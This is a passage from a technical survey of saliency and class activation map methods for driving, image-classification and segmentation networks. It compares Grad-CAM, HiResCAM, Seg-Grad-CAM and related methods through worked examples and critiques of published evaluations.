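| Udacity | about 8 hours | 4.12° | 4.15° to 4.19° |

Attention therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. But 62% of the attended regions in the Comma.ai video and 58% of those in the Hyundai video had no real effect on the prediction, so most of the regions highlighted in the original maps did not explain it.

These percentages may be too high, because masking one region at a time misses redundant evidence. If the left and right lane markings are each enough to keep the car in its lane, hiding either one changes nothing. The filter would then delete both, even though hiding them together might send the car off the road. The filter measures loss of accuracy, so it could also delete a region that misled the network, because hiding that region improves the prediction. A black patch is also unlike anything the network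 saw in training, so some regions may have survived the filter because of the patch itself rather than what it hid.

### Plausible maps and poor driving

NVIDIA added PilotNet's heatmap to the display in its test cars. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows the heatmap highlighting the border between grass and asphalt on a road with no markings, and the lower parts of parked cars on a residential street. By then the network predicted the car's path instead of a steering command, because the path a given steering angle produces also depends on the car and the road surface.

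The same report describes a serious fault that the engineers noticed from the network's behaviour. They tested new versions of the network in a simulator that replays recorded video and warps each frame to show the view from a slightly different position. The warping treats the world as flat, so it distorts lampposts and other upright objects. In 2019, results in the simulator kept improving, but the networks' driving on real roads became less stable. The first clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator. They had learned to use the distortions to follow the path of the human driver in the recording.

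To measure this, the engineers recorded a motorway twice, once with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right. A network that ignores the distortions should steer to the same place in both replays and score 0%, while one that copies the driver's position scores 100%. If the driver was 1 metre to the left and then 1 metre to the right, and the network drove half a metre to each side, it would score 50%. Networks trained on the paths of human drivers often scored above 50%. After the engineers retrained with the centre of the lane as the target, scores fell below 5%.

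This fault would have been hard to see in a heatmap. A highlighted lane marking looks like a sensible cue whether the network is using it to judge the car's position in the lane or picking up faint traces that the warping left on it. Networks used such distortions even in artificial flat scenes, where people couldn't see them.

Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) compared heatmaps with driving more directly in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*. They adapted PilotNet from American roads to Australian highways, where cars keep to the left. For each version of the network, they used integrated gradients to measure the share of its sensitivity that fell to the left of the lane, inside it and to its right.

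| Training | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| American images | 25.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Mirrored American images | 74.97% | 21% | 4.42% |
| Mirrored American images, then Australian images | 53.35% | 27% | 19.2% |

More attention to the left did not mean better left-hand driving. The network trained only on mirrored images attended to the left the most but steered the worst, with a mean squared steering error of 930.03, compared with 3.51 for the network trained on mirrored images and then on Australian ones. Mehraban and colleagues suggest that the first network overcompensated, perhaps by attending to mirrored signs. This may be right, but they then interpret a large share on the left as successful adaptation in one network and as a fault in another, depending on how well each steered. They also excluded the sky, trees and surrounding objects from these shares, so the figures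 could not show whether a network relied on the trees to steer.

### Recent work on driving networks

One response to unreliable maps is to train the network so that its activations are easier to interpret. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) add a term to the training loss that rewards channels for responding in different places. They scale each channel's map so that the map of a channel with the highest average activation sums to 1, take the largest value over all channels at each position, and add up these values. Two such channels that each respond at a single position score 1 if the positions are the same and 2 if they differ. In the driving simulator CARLA, the resulting network committed fewer infractions than the one it was based on. The maps are probably easier to read, but a separate, compact activation can still have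 a weight of zero in the next layer. They therefore also check whether the total brightness of the maps correlates with the control signals. Such a correlation is weaker evidence than showing that a change in the image alters the steering.

In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) returned to removing objects from the scene. They studied PlanT 2.0, a transformer that receives a list of nearby objects and a map of the road instead of a camera image. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they deleted one object at a time and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second or the planned path moved by more than 1.5 metres on average. They then tested whether the network's attention weights identified the same objects.

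On straight roads with one lane in each direction, the most sensitive version of the test found 98.3% of the relevant objects. But even with a threshold chosen for precision, only about 28% of the objects selected by attention on such roads were relevant. Attention mostly fell on the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not it affected the plan. When two objects mattered, on wider roads or at junctions, attention identified fewer than half of them. PlanT 2.0 is a different kind of network from Kim and Canny's, so the percentages are not comparable, but both studies found that many of the things the networks attended to had no measurable effect.

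*What Do They See?* (2026) edits single objects in camera images and measures how far the predicted path moves. Removing an object leaves a space that has to be filled. Kim and Canny used black patches, whereas this paper keeps the scene visually plausible, though the edit could still leave traces that the network responds to.

Removal tests are also slow. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the paths planned by three networks that use six cameras. Its method divides the images into small regions and searches for those that preserve the path when kept and change it when removed. This took 174 to 1,270 seconds per sample, depending on the network. VisualBackProp took 2 milliseconds, although for a much smaller network, so its speed remains an advantage for a display in a car.

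Yang and colleagues then tested whether the maps could warn of collisions, which they counted when the predicted path overlapped an object in the recording. They summarised each map by how concentrated it was over all the images, within each camera's view and between cameras. A risk score based on these summaries was higher for a sample with a predicted collision than for a sample without one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A count of visible objects and measures of their layout did much worse, at 55% to 64%. The maps still gave only a modest warning, and the experiments used recorded scenes in which the networks never controlled a car.

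A map over the image cannot show everything that affects a modern driving network. The models that *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) examines also receive the car's speed, its acceleration and an instruction to turn or go straight. If a network brakes mainly because of the car's current speed, its heatmap could still be brightest on the vehicle ahead, since some part of the map will be brightest however little the image affected the decision.

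*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) distinguishes evidence for an action from evidence against it, which VisualBackProp does not. It edits images by turning a green traffic light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and records how the units of a sparse autoencoder respond. It then increases each unit's activation directly and measures the change in braking. Among the units that responded most to an edit, those whose activation rose generally also increased braking when raised directly. This comparison would reveal a unit that responded to the red light but reduced braking, whereas VisualBackProp would make the light bright whether the unit increased or reduced braking.

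## Class activation maps for image classifiers

A class activation map is a heatmap that combines all the activation maps of one late layer for a chosen class. Unlike VisualBackProp, it includes the network's weights, so each channel counts in proportion to its support for the class and can also count against it. The resulting values are exact shares of the class's logit in some classifiers and approximations in others.

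### The original map and the logit

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived the map for networks that end in global average pooling. This step replaces each channel of the last convolutional layer with its average activation, and one fully connected layer then turns the averages into logits. If A_k(i, j) is the activation of channel k, P the number of positions in the grid, w_ck the weight from channel k to class c, and b_c a constant, the logit is

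a_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck × (1/P) Σ_(i,j) A_k(i, j)

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the result. Summing over the channels first gives a value for every position, and these values form the class activation map:

CAM_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_ck × A_k(i, j)

a_c = b_c + (1/P) Σ_(i,j) CAM_c(i, j)

The logit is therefore the map's average plus a constant. Zhou and colleagues set the constant to zero and write pooling as a sum, so their map is conservative, meaning its values add up exactly to the logit.

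Suppose the grid has four positions and the constant is 0.5. At one position, a channel with a weight of 3 has an activation of 4. At another, a channel with a weight of −1 also has an activation of 4, and all other activations are 0. The map's values are 12, −4, 0 and 0. Their average is 2, and adding the constant gives a logit of 2.5. This is the same calculation as for the last layer of a U-Net, except that the classifier averages the results over the grid instead of giving each pixel its own logit. The shares are exact only for positions in the grid, not for the pixels in each position's large receptive field.

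Many classifiers of the time ended in several fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild them. They removed the last layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and trained the modified networks on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The change raised VGGnet's classification error from 31.2% to 33.4% and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%.

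They then used the maps to locate objects by drawing a box around the largest area with values above 20% of the maximum. Each network had five guesses per image, and a guess counted only if both the class and the box were right. The rebuilt GoogLeNet got all five wrong on 43.0% of the validation images, compared with 50.6% for the original GoogLeNet with boxes drawn from gradient maps. The original network was slightly better at naming the objects, so the improvement came from the boxes.

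### Grad-CAM: gradients in place of weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made the method usable without rebuilding the network. They replace the classifier's weight for each channel with an average gradient, which backpropagation can compute whatever layers follow:

α_ck = (1/P) Σ_(i,j) ∂a_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

GradCAM_c(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_ck × A_k(i, j) )

In a network with global average pooling, the gradient of the logit with respect to each activation in channel k is w_ck / P, so the average gradient is also w_ck / P. Apart from the ReLU, Grad-CAM therefore gives the original map divided by P, and rescaling the map for display removes that factor. In other networks the gradient can vary between positions, so the average only summarises the channel's effect.

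Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU after combining the channels because negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. Without it, their best guess got the class or the box wrong in 75.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 59.7% with it. However, the ReLU makes dark areas ambiguous, since the network may have found nothing there or strong evidence against the class. The remaining values also no longer add up to the logit. In the example above, they would average 3 instead of 2.

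Rescaling removes more information by making the highest value in every map equally bright, so a class with hardly any support can have as vivid a map as the class the network chose. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the two animals. They present this as robustness to deliberate interference, but it also means that a clear map for "cat" is no evidence that the network would label the image "cat".

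Late layers have few positions, so the maps are coarse. For an input 224 pixels wide, VGG-16 gives a 14 × 14 grid, with neighbouring values 16 pixels apart. Selvaraju and colleagues found that bicycles, which are very thin, could vanish from the map. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps located objects progressively worse, because those layers respond to local patterns such as edges. Multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation adds fine detail, but that output hardly changes when the network's weights are randomised. Grad-CAM maps without this added detail do change when the weights are randomised.

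### What averaging the gradients loses

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that the averaging step can highlight places that lowered the score. The smallest example needs one channel on a 2 × 2 grid, followed directly by a fully connected layer with a constant of 0:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
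|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient × activation) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HiResCAM (own gradient × activation) | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4. The gradients average (3 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM makes the two corners equally bright. HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and only then adds up the channels:

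HiResCAM_c(i, j) = Σ_k ∂a_c / ∂A_k(i, j) × A_k(i, j)

Its values add up to 4, and the −2 means the bottom right corner lowered the score. For display, they apply a ReLU to this map too, which leaves that corner dark.

HiResCAM gives exact shares of the score for any network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In many popular classifiers, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, global average pooling comes between these two layers, so all the gradients in a channel are equal. The original class activation map, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then coincide at the last convolutional layer, and the fault that Draelos and Carin identified in Grad-CAM cannot arise there. It can still occur when someone computes Grad-CAM from an earlier layer to get more detail. If several fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer, as in VGG-16, neither Grad-CAM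 nor HiResCAM has any guarantee.

Draelos and Carin had to remove the average pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM. They measured error against the products of weights and activations that HiResCAM computes, so its maps had an error of exactly zero by definition. They also showed crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, and the workers judged Grad-CAM's bright area to be larger for most classes. For dogs, 71% of the answers chose Grad-CAM and 14% chose HiResCAM. In chest scans, Grad-CAM's maps made it look as if a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, whereas HiResCAM's maps highlighted the lungs.

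Grad-CAM's larger areas matched the outlines of objects slightly better. In the modified ResNet, its average IoU with the labelled objects was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin argue that IoU does not measure whether a method is faithful. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map has to highlight the tracks, and its overlap with the train will be poor.

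### What the other variants change

Grad-CAM++ also gives each channel one weight, but it computes that weight from the positive gradients and emphasises positions that contribute strongly. This helps when the evidence is small or appears in several places. Suppose one channel has a gradient of 4 at two of 196 positions, another has a gradient of 1 at 98 positions, and both have zero gradient elsewhere. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, so the first gets about 0.04 and the second gets 0.5, even though the first has the stronger local effect.

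Score-CAM avoids gradients altogether. It enlarges a channel's activation map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask, so that the image stays visible only where the channel responded. The channel's weight is the class score for the masked image minus the score for a black one:

α_ck = S_c(x ∘ H_k) − S_c(x̄)

where H_k is the enlarged map, x̄ is the black image and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A layer with 512 channels requires 512 extra runs of the network. The masked images are also unlike photographs, so the scores may partly reflect the masking.

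Ablation-CAM removes a channel instead, and bases the weight on how much the score falls. This measures the channel's effect directly, but in a network with average pooling it counts activation strength twice. Removing a channel with an average activation of 10 and a classifier weight of 0.2 lowers the logit by 2, as does removing one with an average of 1 and a weight of 2. Ablation-CAM therefore gives the two channels equal weights. It then multiplies these by the activations, which makes the first channel ten times as bright on average, even though both contribute equally to the logit.

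None of these three methods can separate the two corners in the one-channel example, because each gives the channel a single weight, and any positive weight makes the corners equally bright. LayerCAM separates them because, like HiResCAM, it multiplies each activation by its own gradient. Unlike HiResCAM, it treats negative gradients as zero, so it gives the corners 6 and 0, which add up to 6 instead of 4. Because it keeps local differences, LayerCAM also works in earlier layers, and researchers often merge its maps from several depths to combine fine detail with evidence for the class.

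| Method | What it changes | Cost of a map | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradients replace the classifier's weights | One forward and one backward pass | Coarse; averaging can hide where a channel helps or harms |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weights emphasise strong positive gradients | About the same | Still one weight per channel; gradients can be noisy or saturated |
| Score-CAM | Scores of masked images replace gradients | One extra forward pass per channel | Slow; depends on how the masks are made |
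| Ablation-CAM | The fall in score after removing a channel replaces its gradient | One extra partial pass per channel | Slow; still one weight per channel |
| LayerCAM | Each position has its own positive gradient | About the same as Grad-CAM | Drops negative evidence; depends on which layers are merged |
| HiResCAM | Each position has its own signed gradient | About the same as Grad-CAM | Guarantee covers only the last layer of certain networks |
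| Finer-CAM | A difference between logits replaces the logit | About the same as the method it extends | Depends on the class chosen for comparison |

Finer-CAM changes the target score and can use the weighting of several other methods. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, observe that a map for one class also highlights everything that the class shares with similar ones. They explain the difference between two logits instead:

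S = a_c − γ × a_d

where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. With Grad-CAM, this amounts to using the weight α_ck − γ α_dk for channel k.

The difference can matter for speed limit signs. Suppose one channel responds to the red ring and has a weight of 2 for both "speed limit 50" and "speed limit 80", while another responds to the digit 5 and has a weight of 1 for 50 and −1 for 80. If both channels have the same activation, an ordinary map for 50 makes the ring twice as bright as the digit, which correctly shows what supports the logit for 50. The new map subtracts γ times the weight for 80. With γ at 0.6, the weights become 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 for the ring and 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 for the digit. The digit is now twice as bright as the ring because it is what separates 50 from 80.

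Zhang and colleagues tested the method on closely related birds, cars, aircraft and fish. They trained a classifier on top of the image encoder from CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures, and by default combined comparisons with the three most similar classes. The gains over Grad-CAM were modest. When they hid the 5% of pixels that were brightest in the map, the probability of the correct car model fell by 0.060 more than that of its closest rival, compared with 0.055 more for Grad-CAM. This measure favours the new method, because both compare two classes. The usual deletion test showed almost no difference between the methods. The map also depends heavily on which class is used for comparison. For one yellow bird, it highlighted the wing, the head or the back when compared with different similar species.

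### Whether the map changes with the class

On a photograph of a 50 sign, the map for "speed limit 80" should differ from the map for "speed limit 50" wherever the evidence for the two classes differs. This property is called class sensitivity. A randomisation test cannot establish it, because a map can change when the weights are randomised and still be the same for every class.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, devised a test of whether a method's class activation maps differ between classes. For each photograph, they draw one map for the network's most probable class and one for the second most probable, then measure what share of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps have in common. The method passes if a statistical test shows that the median share across all photographs is below 50%. This standard is lenient, because two sets of pixels chosen at random would share about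 5%.

They applied the test to four networks trained on ImageNet, starting with 1,000 photographs for each and keeping those that the network classified correctly. They also tested CASE, their own method. The table shows which methods passed.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | No | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ablation-CAM | No | Yes | No | No |
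| LayerCAM | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Score-CAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Williamson and colleagues conclude that many popular methods fail to isolate the evidence for a class. The overlaps are a good reason to be careful with maps that seem to explain why a network chose one class over another, but they do not prove that the maps are unfaithful. The two most probable classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and a network may recognise both from the dog's head. This is clearest in ResNet, which ends in global average pooling. Grad-CAM drawn from the channels that enter the pooling step shows exactly where the positive contributions to each logit come from and how large they are, so a large overlap there would mean that the same places contribute to both logits.

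Photographs with two different objects are a fairer test because the evidence for each object should be in a different place. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowd workers maps for such photographs and asked which object each map explained. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61% when it was multiplied by Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM therefore added information about the class, though workers were still wrong or unsure about the combined maps in more than a third of cases.

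CASE, like Finer-CAM, compares the target with similar classes. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction:

g⊥ = g − (g · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖²) × ḡ

where g is the target's gradient and ḡ the average for the other classes. If g is (3, 1) for two channels and ḡ is (1, 1), the result is (1, −1). The second channel raised the target's logit, but it now counts against the target because it helped the other classes more than the first channel's excess would suggest. A CASE map therefore explains a contrast between classes instead of the logit. It was also likely to pass the test, since the second most probable class will often be among those whose gradient it removes.

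Whether a method passes can depend on the layer used. All six methods passed on DenseNet when Williamson and colleagues used its last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active on average for each class. Only CASE and Score-CAM passed when they used the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where over a thousand were active. DenseNet also feeds the channels of many earlier layers to its classifier, so maps of the last convolution leave out much of what supports the logit, even though they were more class-sensitive in this test.

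Greater class sensitivity did not make the highlighted pixels more influential overall. On ResNet, hiding the 5% of pixels highlighted most strongly lowered the network's confidence by 0.13 to 0.14 with every method. On VGG, hiding the pixels chosen by LayerCAM or Score-CAM lowered it significantly more than hiding those chosen by CASE. Pixels that support two classes can strongly affect the network's confidence without explaining why one class scored higher than the other.

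### Finding a shortcut in the training data

The best-documented success in the original Grad-CAM work involved a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 on 250 search-engine images of each. The network did well on other images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy in a further test, misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the training set the same size, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test, and the example maps highlighted white coats and stethoscopes.

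The maps helped the team find a specific fault that it could correct, but they were not enough to identify the fault on their own. A highlighted face could also mean that the network was responding to glasses or a surgical cap, and the pattern of errors pointed to gender. The team could have found the imbalance without a heatmap by counting the men and women in the training images.

Traffic signs make this ambiguity worse because their colour, shape and symbol occupy almost the same place. The yellow diamond accounts for many of the IDSIA committee's errors, but a class activation map with a bright centre could not show whether the networks relied on the colour or on the plain surface inside the border. A direct test of the colour would be to turn the centre grey in a clear photograph and measure the change in the logit.

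The design of the IDSIA networks also limits what a map could show. Each cell of their final 3 × 3 grid has a receptive field two-thirds as wide as the image, enough to include both a digit and part of the red ring. Because two fully connected layers follow this grid, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM would be guaranteed to show each cell's share of the logit. A sign classifier with a finer final grid and average pooling would be much easier to explain with class activation maps.

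### The family in 2026

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers that propose or analyse class activation maps. They find that research has moved from explaining one class score using one coarse layer towards combining several layers, comparing classes and explaining transformers. Grad-CAM and its close relatives remain the most convenient tools for a first look because they are fast. Methods without gradients often do better on measures of faithfulness or location, but usually need more computation. Some recent ones need less. ReciproCAM, for example, alters positions in the activation maps instead of masking the image once per channel, and reportedly runs 148 times as fast as Score-CAM.

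No method leads on every measure. In one comparison on VGG-16, newer methods did not consistently improve on older ones when researchers removed or restored the brightest pixels. Most results cannot be compared, because papers use different layers, thresholds and ways of hiding pixels. Eshghi and colleagues recommend that every study report these choices, along with the target score and the number of passes through the network.

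They also warn about maps that rely on other models. Some recent methods use SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, to sharpen their maps, so part of the result reflects what SAM has learned. The crisp outline around a traffic sign could come from SAM, even if the classifier used only the digits.

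## Class activation maps for segmentation networks

Grad-CAM needs a single target score, which for a segmentation network can be the sum of a class's logits over a target region, M. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, introduced this extension and called it Seg-Grad-CAM. The rest of the method is the same as Grad-CAM:

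S = Σ_(r,s)∈M a_c(r, s)

α_ck = (1/N) Σ_(u,v) ∂S / ∂A_k(u, v)

SegGradCAM_c(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_ck × A_k(i, j) )

Here a_c(r, s) is the logit for class c at output pixel (r, s), and N is the number of positions in the channel's grid. M can be a single pixel, all the pixels of one car or the whole image. The method takes the same amount of computation as Grad-CAM, however large M is.

### Seg-Grad-CAM on Cityscapes

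Vinogradova and colleagues trained a U-Net on Cityscapes and drew maps from several of its layers. For one map, M was a single pixel and the class was "flat", which covers surfaces such as road and sidewalk. The bottleneck map was bright mostly over other flat surfaces in the scene, which the team judged plausible.

For another map, M was the whole image and the class was "sky", and the brightest area was a tree. Vinogradova and colleagues suggest that trees may be very informative for recognising sky, which makes sense because the two often share a border. Another possible explanation is that, because M covered the whole image, the target score included the sky logit at the tree's own pixels. Thin branches with sky behind them could have a high sky logit even where the network chose "nature". A channel that responds to branches would then raise the score without affecting how the network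 labels the real sky.

Maps from the first layers showed edges, while those from the bottleneck seemed the most informative. From the bottleneck to the output, the maps looked more and more like the class logits and the final segmentation.

All of this evidence is visual. In their two-page paper, Vinogradova and colleagues did not measure whether the bright areas affected the labels, and they left a quantitative test on synthetic images for later.

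### Bright areas that cannot affect the pixel

A Seg-Grad-CAM map for one pixel can be bright in places that cannot influence that pixel. In the original U-Net, each bottleneck channel has 28 × 28 positions after its last convolution. A single output pixel depends, through the decoder, on at most 5 × 5 of those positions, so the gradients at the other 97% or so are exactly zero. These 25 positions depend on an area at most 204 pixels wide in the 572-pixel-wide input.

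Seg-Grad-CAM uses the gradients correctly up to this point, but then averages them into one weight for the channel and applies that weight everywhere. The smallest example has one channel on a 2 × 2 grid, where only the top left position can affect the chosen pixel:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
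| Seg-Grad-CAM (average gradient × activation) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Elementwise map (own gradient × activation) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients average 1, so the channel shows up in the map everywhere it is active. Draelos and Carin point out that, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients, each channel's part of the map must have the shape of its activation map, or that shape with the signs reversed. M only affects each channel's weight. This is probably why the map for one flat pixel was bright over flat surfaces in general, since channels that respond to road in one place also respond to it elsewhere.

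Vinogradova and colleagues were aware of the problem and suggested cutting off the map outside the area that can affect M. The remaining positions would still share one weight per channel, however, even if some raised the score and others lowered it.

Brightness outside the object can be correct, though. In the photograph of a horse and hurdle from Dreyer and colleagues, the network used the hurdle as context. A faithful map should highlight the hurdle if it lies within the receptive field of the horse's pixels. A pooled map, which averages the gradients, might highlight it because the network used it as context, or only because a useful channel also responds to hurdles.

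### Keeping the gradients in place

Two groups solved the location problem by borrowing from HiResCAM, the method that multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position. Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, apply it directly to the sum over M. They call the result Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM:

SegHiResGradCAM_c(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k ∂S / ∂A_k(i, j) × A_k(i, j) )

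Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, add a setting for how finely the map distinguishes locations. They divide the grid of gradients into windows, replace each window by its mean or maximum, and enlarge the result to its original size before multiplying:

SegXResCAM_c(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k Up( Pool( ∂S / ∂A_k ) )(i, j) × A_k(i, j) )

Pooling the gradients over a window of one position gives Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM, and mean pooling over a window as large as the grid gives Seg-Grad-CAM. Suppose a channel has one row, with activations of (2, 2, 0, 2) and gradients of (4, 0, 0, 0). Mean pooling gives a map of (8, 0, 0, 0) with a window of one position, (4, 4, 0, 0) with a window of two, and (2, 2, 0, 2) with a window of four.

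Hasany and colleagues compared Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM maps for parts of four segmentations: a point on a car, one of two birds, and regions of a stomach and a liver in CT scans. They used a DeepLabV3 for the photographs and a U-Net and a transformer-based network for the scans, and took all the maps from the bottleneck. The Seg-Grad-CAM maps gave little indication of which region they were supposed to explain, while the Seg-XRes-CAM maps were more localised.

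As an independent reference, they used RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how well the region is still segmented. The RISE maps looked more like those of Seg-XRes-CAM. RISE needed 2,000 masked images per explanation, whereas Seg-XRes-CAM needed one forward and one backward pass. The agreement is useful evidence because RISE does not use gradients, but it was judged by eye on four images.

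Hasany and colleagues also ran a small test on two photographs, one of a group of people and one of birds. They kept only the parts of the image where the map exceeded 0.2 and ran the network again. They then compared the new segmentation of the target region with the original using the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. Maximum pooling kept more of the image than mean pooling and gave higher Dice scores. For the bird, mean pooling sometimes failed completely.

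They conclude that maximum pooling is more reliable. However, it can enlarge the bright area by ignoring evidence against the label. For example, if a window contains gradients of −3 and 1, the mean is −1 and the maximum is 1. Where the channel is active, mean pooling counts its response as evidence against the class, while maximum pooling counts it as evidence for the class. A larger bright area makes it easier for the network to repeat its original segmentation.

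Rheude and colleagues also used example images as evidence. They trained U-Nets on Cityscapes, panoramic dental X-rays and CT scans of kidneys, and set M to the pixels that the network had assigned to the chosen class or object. For cars in a Cityscapes scene, Seg-Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the sky, the trees and the street, while the elementwise map highlighted only the cars. The difference was greater in the medical images, where only the elementwise map was bright around the right structure for an upper wisdom tooth and a kidney tumour. Rheude had already presented the method at a medical imaging workshop in October 2023, the same year as *Seg-XRes-CAM*.

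A map that stays on the car is plausible but not necessarily more faithful, because the network may also have used the asphalt beneath it. A stronger argument for elementwise maps is that they cannot highlight a position where the gradient is zero. This rules out the errors outside the receptive field but does not guarantee correct values inside it. HiResCAM's guarantee for certain classifiers does not apply to maps computed at a U-Net's bottleneck, because several convolutions and ReLUs lie between the bottleneck and the output.

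Hasany and colleagues also found that the elementwise maps were often so fine that the network could not reproduce its segmentation from the highlighted pixels alone. Rheude and colleagues warn that the maps are less useful for wrongly labelled pixels, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

*Seg-Eigen-CAM* (Chung and Ying, 2025) tries to remove the faint background responses that often remain in elementwise maps. It multiplies each activation by the absolute value of its gradient, then uses singular value decomposition to find the combination of channels that accounts for most of the variation between positions. This combination gives a single map whose sign is arbitrary, so the method reverses the sign if the largest negative value is greater in magnitude than the largest positive one.

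Taking absolute values removes the distinction between positions that raise the class score and positions that lower it. If two positions each have an activation of 2 and their gradients are 3 and −1, the products become 6 and 2, although the second position lowered the score. The rule for choosing the sign also assumes that the strongest response supports the class, which is what the map is meant to show.

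Chung and Ying tested four methods on 4,411 photographs from the COCO dataset, using three segmentation networks. They kept only the highlighted parts of each image and measured the Dice score. Seg-XRes-CAM had the highest Dice score for most classes, while Seg-Eigen-CAM did best on a measure they devised, the Dice score divided by the share of the image kept.

This ratio strongly favours small maps. A map that keeps 2% of the image and reaches a Dice score of 0.2 gets 10, while one that keeps 40% and reaches 0.9 gets only 2.25, even though the first map preserves very little of the segmentation. Every pixel with a value above zero also counted as highlighted, however faint. For a photograph of a dog, Seg-XRes-CAM had a Dice score of 0.79 and a ratio of 0.99, so it must have kept about 80% of the image. Much of that area may have been too faint to notice.

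Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, combine an elementwise map with direct interventions on the image. They divide the image into a 14 × 14 grid, hide one cell at a time, and record how much the average probability of the class over M falls. If A_g is the gradient map and A_r is the map of these falls, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the combined map is

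A = α × A_g × (1 + β × A_r) + (1 − α) × A_r

with α = 0.65 and β = 0.35. A place where both maps equal 1 gets about 1.23. A place that only the gradient map highlights gets 0.65, and one that only the masking highlights gets 0.35. The combination beat the elementwise map on a deletion test in every run of their benchmark, although masking on its own did better still. The fixed grid is a disadvantage for road scenes, because it can miss thin structures such as poles.

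Many applied studies still use pooled gradients. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), for instance, uses them to explain the segmentation of brain tumours in 3D scans. It draws a separate map for each block of the scan, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and then joins them into a heatmap of the whole brain. As a result, a block with hardly any evidence of a tumour can contain spots as bright as those in a block full of tumour.

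### Whether the values should add up to the logit

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues argue that a map for a segmentation network should be conservative, meaning that its values add up to the score it explains. Even a map that looks sensible can fail this requirement. The idea comes from image classification, where *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) describes conservation as the goal of class activation maps in general and proposes a method called Extended-CAM.

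For segmentation, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues apply the requirement to every output pixel separately. If L_c(i, j; r, s) is the contribution of position (i, j) to the logit for class c at output pixel (r, s), the map is conservative when

Σ_(i,j) L_c(i, j; r, s) = a_c(r, s)

for every output pixel. The map for a target region M is the sum of the maps for its pixels. Checking only the total over M would be a weaker test because errors could cancel. If two pixels have logits of 4 and 6, maps that add up to 7 and 3 have the correct total of 10, but both are wrong.

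The table shows why several methods fail, according to Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues.

| Method | Why its values do not add up to the logit |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and Seg-Grad-CAM | They average the gradients over the whole grid |
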